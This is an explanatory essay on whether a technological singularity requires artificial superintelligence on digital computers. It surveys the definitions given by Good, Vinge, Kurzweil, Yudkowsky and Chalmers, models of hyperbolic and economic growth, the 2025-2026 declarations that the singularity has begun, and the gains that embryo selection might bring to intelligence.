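# Does a technological singularity require artificial superintelligence on digital computers?

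## What "technological singularity" means and how it came to be equated with artificial superintelligence

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point or period at which technology changes so fast or so deeply that human affairs cannot go on as before. Most people who use the phrase today imagine it beginning when engineers write a computer program about as intelligent as they are. In this scenario, the program improves its own design, the improved version does so better, and before long machines are far more intelligent than humans.

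That story combines several ideas that do not have to go together. One is the upheaval itself. Another is *superintelligence*, meaning any intellect that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all domains, whatever it is made of. *Artificial superintelligence* is superintelligence in a built system rather than in an enhanced human or a group of people. In the story, this system also runs on a digital computer, the ordinary kind found in offices and data centres. The writers who introduced and spread the idea of a singularity disagreed about which of these elements a singularity requires.

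### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" in this sense goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, though only at second hand. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary, his friend and fellow mathematician Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in human life. Humanity seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity" in its history, after which people could not go on living as they had. Ulam described the conversation in a single sentence, in his own words, and mentioned neither thinking machines nor superhuman minds. The obituary also covers the theory of computing and automata, which occupied much of von Neumann's later career, but Ulam did not connect that work to the singularity.

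The idea of a machine that designs better machines came from Irving John Good, a British statistician. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then follow. Six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) gave the argument its lasting form. He defined an *ultraintelligent machine* as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

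Good's definition requires a machine, which he thought would have to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units working at once as in a brain. He guessed that it would be a vast artificial neural net controlled by an ordinary electronic computer, rather than simply a program on one. Each artificial neuron might carry a tiny radio transmitter and receiver, and two neurons would connect by tuning to nearby frequencies. This design is hard to classify as digital or not, because in one passage the strength of a connection depends on the accuracy of the tuning, which is a continuous quantity, while in another it steps through a discrete set of values. Good also wrote about chemical neurons, and about small early machines that might use DNA. He wondered, presumably as a joke, whether some whales are already ultraintelligent, since one estimate gave a whale three times as many neurons as a human.

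Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, attached the word to the mechanism, first in a magazine article of 1983 and then in the essay that brought the term into wide use. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, predicted a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. Its cause would be the creation, by technology, of entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and he listed four routes by which this might happen:

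1. Researchers develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as superhumanly intelligent entities.
3. Interfaces between computers and people become so intimate that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists find ways to improve natural human intellect.

Vinge saw the number of routes as another reason to expect the event. He grouped networks and interfaces as *intelligence amplification*, which means using tools to raise human abilities instead of building a separate mind. He thought this was very likely an easier route than pure AI, because the hardest problems are already solved in humans. He wrote in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test.

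Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, there would only be a glut of technical riches that nobody could properly absorb. He therefore distinguished his idea from von Neumann's, which he took to be about normal progress.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil returned to a definition closer to von Neumann's. The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, defines the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that it irreversibly transforms human life. Kurzweil estimated that the rate of technical innovation doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of its opening years. Although his definition does not mention superhuman intelligence, it is prominent in his forecast.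 He expected people to merge with their technology, partly through microscopic robots in the capillaries of the brain, until no distinction remained between human and machine. The nonbiological part of this combined intelligence would at least double in power every year while the biological part stayed the same, so the nonbiological part would eventually predominate. He also expected machines to improve their own designs in a cycle too fast for unaided humans to follow.

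### Three schools and three senses

By 2007 people had conflated these meanings. In a short essay, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) separated them into three schools, each with a core claim and a stronger claim.

- *Accelerating change*, the school of Kurzweil. Technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up, which makes the recent past a poor guide to the future. In the strong version the curves are smooth enough for forecasters to date inventions in advance.
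- *Event horizon*, the school of Vinge. Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the world will then differ in kind from anything before it. In the strong version nobody can predict that world at all, because predicting a mind takes a mind at least as capable.
- *Intelligence explosion*, the school of Good and of Yudkowsky himself. Intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that creates minds smarter than the smartest humans closes a loop. In the strong version the loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction: each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, until the process hits physical limits.

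The schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This forecaster would be predicting what the event-horizon school considers unpredictable, and assuming a pace of progress that an intelligence explosion would exceed.

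Yudkowsky's main example of the closed loop involves brain-computer interfaces rather than AI. He imagined that humans with these interfaces would use their added intelligence to design the next generation of them. Computer hardware first comes up in the strong claim, in which progress speeds up from the timescale of neurons to that of transistors.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished three senses of "singularity". In the loose sense, ever more rapid technological change leads to unpredictable consequences. The moderate sense, which Chalmers took as the core meaning, is Good's intelligence explosion. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity.

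A singularity in the strict sense could arise from repeated doublings of computer speed. Suppose that chip designers double the speed of computers every two years of their own working time, and that the designers are themselves programs running on the newest chips. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If each generation is also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence passes every finite level by the same date. Infinite speed and intelligence are physically impossible, as Chalmers granted, but he thought the process might still carry both far beyond the human range. The exponential growth that Kurzweil described differs because it remains finite at every date, though its graph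 can look almost vertical.

The table sorts the definitions by what they contain. For Yudkowsky's schools it goes by the core claims.

| Version | Superhuman intelligence in the definition? | A machine? | A digital computer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, as Ulam reported him | No | No | No |
| Good's intelligence explosion | Yes, far above human | Yes | No |
| Vinge | Yes, at any level above human | Only in some of the routes | No |
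| Kurzweil | No | No, only "technology" | No |
| Accelerating change | No | No | No |
| Event horizon | Yes | AI as one example | No |
| Intelligence explosion, in Yudkowsky's wording | Yes | No | No |
| Chalmers, loose sense | No | No | No |
| Chalmers, moderate sense | Yes | Yes, taken over from Good | No |
| Chalmers, strict sense | Yes, without limit | Only in the worked example | Only in the worked example |

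Four of the ten do not require superhuman intelligence, and none requires a digital computer. However, the calculation behind the strict sense depends on minds that speed up whenever their hardware does, and brains do not speed up this way.

### Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion

Whether an explosion in the moderate sense will happen is a separate matter from what the word means, and Chalmers set out the case for it as a formal argument. He used three labels. *AI* is artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human. *AI+* is artificial intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human. *AI++*, his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

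1. There will be AI, before long (the *equivalence premise*).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (the *extension premise*).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after (the *amplification premise*).
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Every line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to ban the research.

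Chalmers gave two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine (a complex system of parts that obey laws), that humans will be able to emulate it closely, and that the emulation would be AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so humans, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

The extension premise depends on how the first AI comes about. An *extendible method* is a way of making intelligence that people can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing, though Chalmers allowed that genetic engineering might change this. Brain emulation on its own has a similar limit, because once the copy is accurate, further accuracy adds no intelligence. Machine learning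 and artificial evolution look more promising, since researchers can usually improve a learning algorithm or run it for longer. Chalmers expected AI to come from an extendible method, or from a method that would soon help researchers find an extendible one.

The argument depends mostly on the amplification premise, which requires what Chalmers called the *proportionality thesis*, that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the thesis holds and each generation of AI designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. After 49 generations the systems are over a hundred times as intelligent as the first. Now suppose returns diminish, so that a gain of 10 per cent makes possible a further gain of only 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The product 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … levels off at about 1.21, so even infinitely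 many improvements yield a total gain of only about 21 per cent. Chalmers thought that denying the proportionality thesis was perhaps the most promising reply open to an opponent. He noted, though, that the thesis only has to hold for some class of systems that humans can build, and for enough steps to reach AI++.

Chalmers restated the argument for readers who doubt that any single quantity deserves the name "intelligence". His version requires only one capacity that amplifies itself. Programming skill would qualify if a system with more of it could write systems with still more. Other capacities that people care about, such as some kinds of reasoning, would then rise to the extent that they correlate with that skill.

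The argument has "artificial" in every premise, but Chalmers used the word broadly. He counted an enhanced human as artificial if their cognitive system had nonbiological parts, such as a brain implant, so a sufficiently intelligent person with an implant would be a case of AI+. Only wholly biological enhancement clearly falls outside his definition. He also pointed out that the idea of a singularity doesn't require an AI to be a computational system. If the brain depends on a physical process that no computer can reproduce, engineers might still build a device that uses the same process.

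### What a digital computer is

"Digital computer" has a more exact meaning than the other terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* defines digital computers as machines that manipulate strings of discrete, unambiguously distinguishable states, in practice 0s and 1s, using discrete operations that depend on each state's position in the string. Their mathematical model is the Turing machine, a device Alan Turing described in the 1930s that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a finite list of instructions. Turing showed that some of these machines are universal, meaning that they can do the work of any other Turing machine if given the right instructions on their tape. A modern digital computer is universal in the same sense, until it runs out of time or memory. But no Turing machine can compute most functions on the natural numbers, because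 all the possible lists of instructions can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, while there are too many functions to number that way. Whether human thought ever relies on one of these uncomputable functions is disputed.

Unlike a digital computer, an analog computer operates on continuously varying quantities, and a quantum computer operates on states that cannot be unambiguously distinguished from one another. Something is not a computer just because a computer can simulate it. Rivers, for example, do not compute, even though programs model them.

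### How the meaning narrowed

If no definition requires a digital computer, the association must have come from somewhere else, and part of it comes from Good's wording. He wrote "machine" when he described his loop, and Vinge, Kurzweil and Chalmers all reprinted the passage. The loop would work for any mind able to design better minds, and Yudkowsky later stated it in that general form.

Forecasting narrowed the idea further. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based those dates on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which matters to every route on his list except the biological one. In the same essay he considered what might prevent the singularity. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had both argued against machine minds, and Vinge conceded that if either was right, "we might never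 see a Singularity." Hardware would grow very powerful, but nothing would wake up, and progress would level off because nobody could automate the design work. This conflicts with his own list, because human brains might still be improved by biological means even if computers cannot think. Vinge himself remarked that people who speak of creating superhuman beings are usually imagining an AI project, and he seems to have done the same in this passage.

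Chalmers concentrated on non-biological systems because he suspected that a brain with a biological core would run into limits of speed and architecture, making enhancement at best a first stage. He accepted that genes, drugs, surgery or implants might produce greater-than-human intelligence and even begin an intelligence explosion. His view is a reasonable guess about where an explosion would end up, but it leaves open what could start one.

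The meaning of "superintelligence" has changed in the same way. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defined it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, without specifying what the intellect must consist of. The word now almost always means AI. The companies and laboratories with "superintelligence" in their names build AI, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was referring to AI when he declared in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived. AI has also come to mean software on digital computers. Good imagined his neural net as a physical mesh of parts, whereas the neural networks behind today's AI models are long lists of numbers that digital chips store and multiply. The association between AI and digital computers therefore comes from how engineers now build AI, not from a theory of intelligence.

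Once the terms have merged this far, a critic can seem to dispose of the singularity by finding a limit to what digital computers can do. Spelled out, the reasoning is:

1. A technological singularity requires superintelligence.
2. Superintelligence would have to be artificial intelligence on digital computers.
3. Digital computers cannot reach superintelligence.
4. So there will be no technological singularity.

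Premises 1 and 2 together make up the *single-route assumption* that a singularity could come only from artificial superintelligence on digital computers. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject at least one premise. The following sections test each premise, beginning with whether runaway change needs superintelligence.

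## Runaway growth without superintelligence

The first premise, that a technological singularity requires superintelligence, is false if humans or machines of human-level ability can drive runaway change. Whether they can do so depends partly on the mathematics of growth and partly on what has held growth back so far.

### Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date

Let A be the level of technology. The simplest assumption is that people add to technology in proportion to what they already have, so dA/dt = kA, where k is a constant. A then grows exponentially. Each doubling takes the same amount of time, so A never reaches infinity.

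Suppose instead that better technology also raises the percentage growth rate. The equation becomes dA/dt = kA², and the yearly growth rate, kA, doubles whenever A does. If A starts at 1, the solution is A = 1/(1 − kt). With k = 0.01 a year, A doubles after 50 years, again after another 25, and again after another 12.5. These intervals keep halving and add up to 100 years, so A grows without limit as year 100 approaches. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, and the growth that leads to it is *hyperbolic*. The table compares hyperbolic growth with exponential growth that starts at the same rate of 1 per cent a year.

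| Year | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 75 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 87.5 | 2.40 | 8 |
| 99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 100 | 2.72 | infinite |

Any power of A above 1, not just the square, makes A reach infinity at a finite date. Weaker feedback only postpones that date. With the same k, lowering the power from 2 to 1.1 moves it from year 100 to year 1,000.

No real quantity becomes infinite, so any equation that predicts infinite growth by a finite date must stop describing the world before that date. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives hyperbolic population growth as an approximation that holds only while the feedback is weak, so it is least reliable close to its own singularity. The practical question is how far growth gets before something stops it.

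### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

The best-known forecast of this kind was about people. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, at the University of Illinois, published a paper in *Science* entitled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They collected 24 estimates of world population over roughly two thousand years and fitted this formula to them, with t as the year:

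N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent is close enough to 1 that the curve is almost exactly the hyperbola of the worked example. Von Foerster and his colleagues explained that crowded fruit flies in a bottle compete for food, whereas humans communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might improve each member's living conditions and grow even faster. The exact day, 13 November, was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, as the physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025) pointed out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*.

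The formula fit world population well for about three decades. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) dates when population began to fall behind it to around 1993, while Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, had population still ahead of the formula in 1994. The disagreement is small, since the formula gives about 5.6 billion for 1994, very close to the real figure. For the middle of 2023, however, it gives about 54 billion, when the actual population was 8.06 billion.

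Yakovenko repeated the exercise with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted 1/N instead of the population N, because hyperbolic growth makes 1/N fall along a straight line to zero. The plot showed two regimes where von Foerster had assumed one. Around 1700 the line became about four times as steep, which Yakovenko attributed to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. The new line would reach zero, meaning an infinite population, in 2030, but the data bent away from it after 2000. Yakovenko predicted a population peak of 8.23 billion in 2030, but that date follows largely from the shape of the curve he chose to avoid infinity. The United Nations projection, which Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026) cites, has a peak near 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and seems a better guide.

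Critics complained from the start that the formula had no proper model behind it. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) reports that later fits produced exponents from 0.7 to 1. That spread weakens the claim to a precise law, but any positive exponent still leads to an infinite population. Biology would have prevented this, because ten years before the predicted date the formula requires population to grow by about 10 per cent a year, far more than human reproduction can sustain. People chose smaller families well before they reached that limit, and IBTimes UK puts today's global birth rate at slightly under half that of 1960.

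In *1960*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2019) treated the episode as a singularity that humanity cancelled. In his account, more people produced more technology, and more technology supported more people. The loop broke when prosperity stopped leading to population growth. People could still use their wealth to buy machines, but machines could not do research, so the supply of new researchers no longer kept pace with wealth. Alexander suggested that AI might close the loop again by converting money into researchers directly. The historical loop ran on ordinary human minds, so a program that did the work of an ordinary researcher would be enough to restart it.

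### Economic models of explosive growth

Economists have worked out what would happen if machines replaced the missing people. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) distinguishes growth that accelerates forever but stays finite at every date from growth that becomes infinite at a finite date.

The milder kind of runaway growth requires only that machines take over all the jobs people already do in producing goods. Output then equals technology multiplied by capital, and a shortage of labour no longer limits it. People save a fixed share of output and invest it in more machines, so capital grows at a rate proportional to the level of technology. Suppose technology improves by 2 per cent a year, which doubles it about every 35 years. Ignoring wear and tear, an economy that grows by 5 per cent a year now will grow by 10 per cent a year in 35 years and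 by 20 per cent a year in 70.

For infinity at a finite date, machines have to contribute to research as well, although they need not take it over. Human workers (L) and human researchers (S) both remain in the relevant equations:

dK/dt = s · A^σ · K^α · L^(1−α)

dA/dt = A^φ · K^β · S^λ

K is capital and s is the share of output that people save. The exponents measure how much each ingredient contributes. The most disputed one is φ, which is positive if existing ideas make new ones easier to find and negative if the easy ideas have gone. With constant numbers of workers and researchers, and with α and φ below 1, the outcome depends on one quantity:

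γ = σ/(1−α) × β/(1−φ)

The first fraction is the percentage by which an economy's capital eventually grows when its technology improves by 1 per cent. The second is the percentage by which its technology eventually improves when its capital grows by 1 per cent. If their product is greater than 1, each round of feedback produces a larger gain than the one before, and output becomes infinite at a finite date. If the product is less than 1, growth fades.

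The β needed for an explosion depends heavily on φ. Suppose, for illustration, that α is one third, a conventional value, and σ is 1, so that the first fraction is 1.5. If φ is 0, β must exceed two thirds, which means that doubling the machines in research, with the number of human researchers unchanged, must raise the output of ideas by at least 59 per cent. If φ is −1, β must exceed four thirds, and the same doubling must multiply the output of ideas by more than 2.5, which is a demanding requirement.

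These equations do not include a superhuman mind. Aghion, Jones and Jones observed, however, that superintelligence might be a result of such an explosion rather than its cause, since technology in the model improves at every task, including thinking.

The main reason to doubt a growth explosion is that the tasks machines can't speed up limit production. Suppose a product takes ten hours of work and machines eliminate nine of them. Output per hour rises tenfold and then stops rising, because the tenth hour remains. Economists call such tasks poor substitutes for one another. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2021) treated substitution as the deciding issue. If computing can replace other inputs easily enough, growth takes off, and signs such as faster productivity growth and a rising share of income for owners of capital should appear beforehand. Most of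 his tests for a coming takeoff were negative, but his data end well before the present AI boom, so they are weak evidence about the economy of 2026.

Recent models differ mainly over whether the weak links last. *GATE* (Erdil and colleagues, 2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, assumes that enough computing power would eventually automate every task, and growth in its standard runs rises to many times its historical rate. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calibrates a model to the record of past automation, in which hard-to-automate tasks have persistently slowed growth. The model includes the full feedback loop between automation and ideas, and growth accelerates, but output is only about 4 per cent above trend by 2040 and 19 per cent by 2060. The past is a reasonable guide if AI spreads from task to task as earlier machines did, but a poor one if a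 single kind of system can learn nearly all the remaining tasks at about the same time.

Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) gives a more dramatic figure. In an extreme scenario by economists at the AI company Anthropic, US output rises from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. That is roughly 9 per cent growth a year, which would transform a rich economy. But output would still take about eight years to double, far slower than the near-vertical growth of a singularity.

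### The speed explosion

One route to infinity does depend on computers. *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985), by Ray Solomonoff, a founder of AI research, imagines a fixed yearly budget that buys machines, each able to do a computer scientist's job. The more scientists there are, human or machine, the faster they bring down the price of computing, and the more machines the next budget buys. If C is the size of this combined community, these assumptions lead again to the hyperbolic equation, dC/dt = *a*C² plus a constant, where *a* is set by how fast the scientists make progress. Yudkowsky's *Staring into the Singularity* (1996) has the simpler version that Chalmers later used, in which programs design their own chips.

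Every machine in Solomonoff's community could be exactly as able as a human scientist. Whether the explosion involves superintelligence then depends on whether speed counts as intelligence. A human-level mind running a million times faster than a brain would do a year of thinking in about half a minute. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and thought strong superhumanity would have to be different in kind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might live through a thousand years without reaching a single human insight.

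The argument's arithmetic has a weakness, because faster chips speed up thinking but not factories. Suppose that in Chalmers's example, where the design times add up to four years, every generation of chips also needs three months of manufacturing. The first ten doublings now take about six and a half years, and after that speed doubles roughly every three months. Speed still grows sixteenfold every year, but the growth is now exponential and no longer reaches infinity in a finite time.

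### Molecular nanotechnology and Vinge's objection

Some writers also use "singularity" for upheavals that would come from control over matter. The usual example is molecular nanotechnology, a hypothetical technology in which machines build objects by placing individual molecules. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined an assembler that could copy itself in a thousand seconds. If each copy did the same, there would be more than 68 billion assemblers after ten hours, or 36 doublings. They would need raw materials, energy and instructions, but no intelligence of their own.

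If such machines existed, they could soon end scarcity of most manufactured goods, or destroy a great deal by accident. After either, human affairs arguably could not go on as before. But the machines' numbers would grow exponentially only until materials ran out, and copying does not produce new designs. Someone would still have to work out how to build a heart valve or a rocket from molecules, so after the first burst, progress would be only as fast as the designers. The case that nanotechnology could bring about a singularity without superintelligence is therefore stronger if "singularity" means sudden upheaval than if it means runaway progress.

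Vinge would have counted neither as a singularity, only as part of what he called a glut of technical riches, so the first premise is true by his definition. But his forecast that progress would level off without greater intelligence was an empirical claim. He expected the levelling to begin in the early 2000s and thought people would probably see the period as a golden age.

The forecast supports the first premise less than it seems to. It assumed that nobody could automate hardware design, but machines only as good as ordinary engineers could do that work. Vinge would answer that this stage could not last, because he had little doubt that people who could build a human-equivalent machine would build a more intelligent one shortly afterwards. He may well be right, but a critic who believes that superintelligence is impossible can't use that answer. If machines can match researchers but never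 far exceed them, the loop in the economic models can still run, and whether it explodes depends on γ and on the weak links.

So the premise holds for Vinge's singularity and Good's intelligence explosion, which include superhuman intelligence by definition, but not for the wider sense that von Neumann and Kurzweil used. Growth without superintelligence might be too slow to count as a singularity even in that sense, but that is a question for economics, and the limits of digital minds don't settle it.

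### Declarations that the singularity has begun

Several business leaders announced in 2025 and 2026 that the singularity had arrived, but they did not all mean the same thing. Sam Altman came close to announcing it in June 2025. His essay *The Gentle Singularity* opens by saying that humanity is "past the event horizon" and close to building digital superintelligence, so he placed the start of the process before the superintelligence he expected from it. He described AI's help with AI research as an early, "larval" form of self-improvement, distinct from a system that rewrites its own code unaided. In July 2026 he said that the world was now in the singularity, while describing the change as one continuous exponential with no single tipping point. An exponential has no singularity in the mathematical sense. His usage fits accelerating change in the present and an intelligence explosion in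 the future.

Elon Musk wrote on X in January 2026 that the singularity had begun, according to The Free Press Journal's *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1*. Without further detail, this claim is compatible with almost any of the definitions.

The payments company Stripe (2026) was much more specific, dating the beginning of the singularity to 1 January in its August 2026 letter to investors. It conceded that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps already overworked", but cited a large change in long-run trends, above all in the rate at which people start new firms. Stripe's co-founder Patrick Collison had already greeted an audience on 29 April with "day 119 of the singularity", according to the transcript of *Opening remarks and product keynote*. He called this a bit tongue in cheek, "but only a bit", and showed a chart of new businesses launching on Stripe each month,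 which had turned sharply upwards since the start of the year.

This is accelerating change in the simplest sense, and it doesn't require superintelligence. The evidence is limited, though, because the number of businesses on Stripe rises both when more people found companies and when more founders choose Stripe. Stripe also gains from excitement about AI. Primack and Lawler (2026) reported in *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun* that 88 per cent of the firms on the Forbes list of 50 leading AI companies build on its platform. A few months of data also can't distinguish a one-off jump from growth that feeds on itself.

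The Free Press Journal, reporting on the letter from the payments company Stripe, explained the singularity as the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and improves itself without human input. Stripe had made no such claim, but a reader could easily conclude that it had announced the arrival of superintelligence.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the most considered of these declarations in a lecture to finance officials in Bangkok in October 2026. "The singularity is here," he said, according to Asianet Newsable, arguing that convincing evidence of it had appeared during the year. He pointed to AI's contributions to mathematics, physics and biology, and described a loop in which better AI helps scientists make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, and these support better AI. To convey the scale of the change, he asked what it would mean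 to run hundreds or thousands of copies of himself. Those copies would be no more intelligent than Clark, so his example involves more researchers rather than superhuman ones, much as in the economic models. The news agency Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), drawing on Reuters, defined his "singularity" as AI development outpacing human control, which is a different idea from the loop he described.

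Clark did not think that AI was already improving itself without people, so the singularity he declared in Bangkok still involved human researchers. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026) reported that in May 2026 he gave odds of about 60 per cent that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to train a more powerful successor with no human involvement. By October he considered 2027 the most likely year, according to Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026).

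## Superintelligence through genetic and other biological enhancement

The fourth route on Vinge's list is to improve natural human intellect by biological means. This requires no artificial mind. If it can lead to superintelligence, premise 2 is false, because superintelligence would not have to be artificial intelligence on digital computers. An early version of this route is already on sale to people having children by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs in a laboratory and transfer an embryo to the womb.

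### Choosing among embryos

An IVF cycle usually produces several embryos. A laboratory can take a few cells from each, read the DNA and calculate a *polygenic score*, which adds up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants on a trait. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score. Nobody alters any DNA, so the child is one the couple might have had anyway. Researchers estimate the effects of the variants by comparing the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with, for example, their results on a reasoning test.

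The scores of one couple's embryos form roughly a bell curve. Let s be the standard deviation of that curve in IQ points, which measures how widely the scores spread around their average. Then

expected gain = m(n) × s

where m(n) is how far above average the best of n embryos can be expected to lie, in standard deviations. This number grows slowly because a bell curve thins out quickly towards its ends. The hundredth embryo has only a 1 in 100 chance of beating the 99 before it, and if it does, it usually wins by very little.

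Shulman and Bostrom (2014) made the best-known estimates in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they simulated ten million couples and set s at 7.5 points.

| Embryos to choose from | m(n) | Expected gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 |

The calculation for the ten-embryo row starts with the standard deviation of IQ in the whole population, which is 15, giving a variance of 225. If common genetic variants account for half of this variance, they contribute 112.5. About half of that is variation between children of the same parents, which leaves 56.25, or a standard deviation of 7.5. The best of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of about 11.5 IQ points (1.54 × 7.5). Having 1,000 embryos instead of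 ten only about doubles the gain.

This calculation assumes that the score perfectly captures the effects of the common variants. A less accurate score reduces s, and every gain in the table shrinks in proportion.

### How good the scores are

Choosing an embryo depends only on differences between siblings, which polygenic scores predict less well than differences between strangers. People with similar DNA tend to live in the same regions and share social circumstances. As Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* explains, a score can therefore count the effects of those circumstances as biological. Siblings share a family background, so comparing them removes most of this error. The scores also work poorly for people without European ancestry, because the data include few of them.

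Several companies nevertheless sell predictions of intelligence. *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026) describes one of them, Herasight, as screening for IQ, height and longevity. Another, Nucleus Genomics, advertised a gain of 14 IQ points in September 2026. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), that is the expected gap between the best and the worst of ten embryos. The expected gain over an average embryo is about 7 points when choosing the best of ten, and about 5 when choosing the best of five. Researchers in 2019 estimated the gain from five embryos at about 2.5 points.

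Nucleus's arithmetic is consistent. The company tested its score on about 40,000 siblings and reported that it accounts for 19 per cent of the variance in cognitive ability between them. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, the standard deviation between them is about 10.6 points. So s is √0.19 × 10.6, or about 4.6 points, and 1.54 × 4.6 is about 7 points.

The 19 per cent figure is harder to accept. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* describes a simulation in which genes account for only 14 per cent of the variance in IQ once family background is excluded. Even an optimal predictor then gains only about 6 points from ten embryos, so Nucleus's real score would be outperforming a perfect one. Part of the conflict may arise because Nucleus adjusted its figure for the unreliability of the test. An independent trial would provide better evidence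 than either calculation.

The US advertising industry's watchdog recommended in September 2026 that Nucleus stop implying it can accurately identify which embryo will be smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. Both could be partly right, because choosing embryos by score can raise average intelligence even if it often picks the wrong embryo. If the 19 per cent figure is correct, the higher-scoring of two embryos would become the more intelligent sibling about 64 per cent of the time. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had gone further in December 2025, concluding that the technology was unproven and that clinics should not yet use it.

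Practical losses reduce the gain further, since the best embryo may not survive storage or may fail to implant. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based mainly on data from 2016 and 2017, put the gain from ten embryos at about 3 IQ points with the best genetic score then available. When it modeled two groups of IVF patients using their actual egg counts and failures, the estimated gain fell to 0.39 and 0.68 points. Genetic scores have improved since then, but these practical losses still reduce the gain.

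### Selection over many generations

A single round of embryo selection can't go beyond what one couple might have had by luck. Shulman and Bostrom described *iterated embryo selection*, which would accumulate gains over generations without waiting for anyone to grow up. Scientists would choose the best embryos, turn stem cells from them into sperm and eggs within about six months, and cross these to make new embryos. They would then choose again, and only embryos from the last round would become children.

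The gains compound because each batch of embryos starts near the level of its selected parents. If the embryos chosen from several couples are each 11.5 points above average, the next batch will centre on about that level, and its best members might be 23 points above average. Later gains are smaller because selection reduces the variation between embryos. Crossing close relatives would also bring harmful recessive genes together, so the process needs either many unrelated donors or some selection against those genes. Shulman and Bostrom gave only upper limits for the total gain, which were less than 65 points after five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten and less than 130 after ten rounds. They expected ordinary embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, and reserved "very large changes" for selection combined with lab-grown sperm and eggs.

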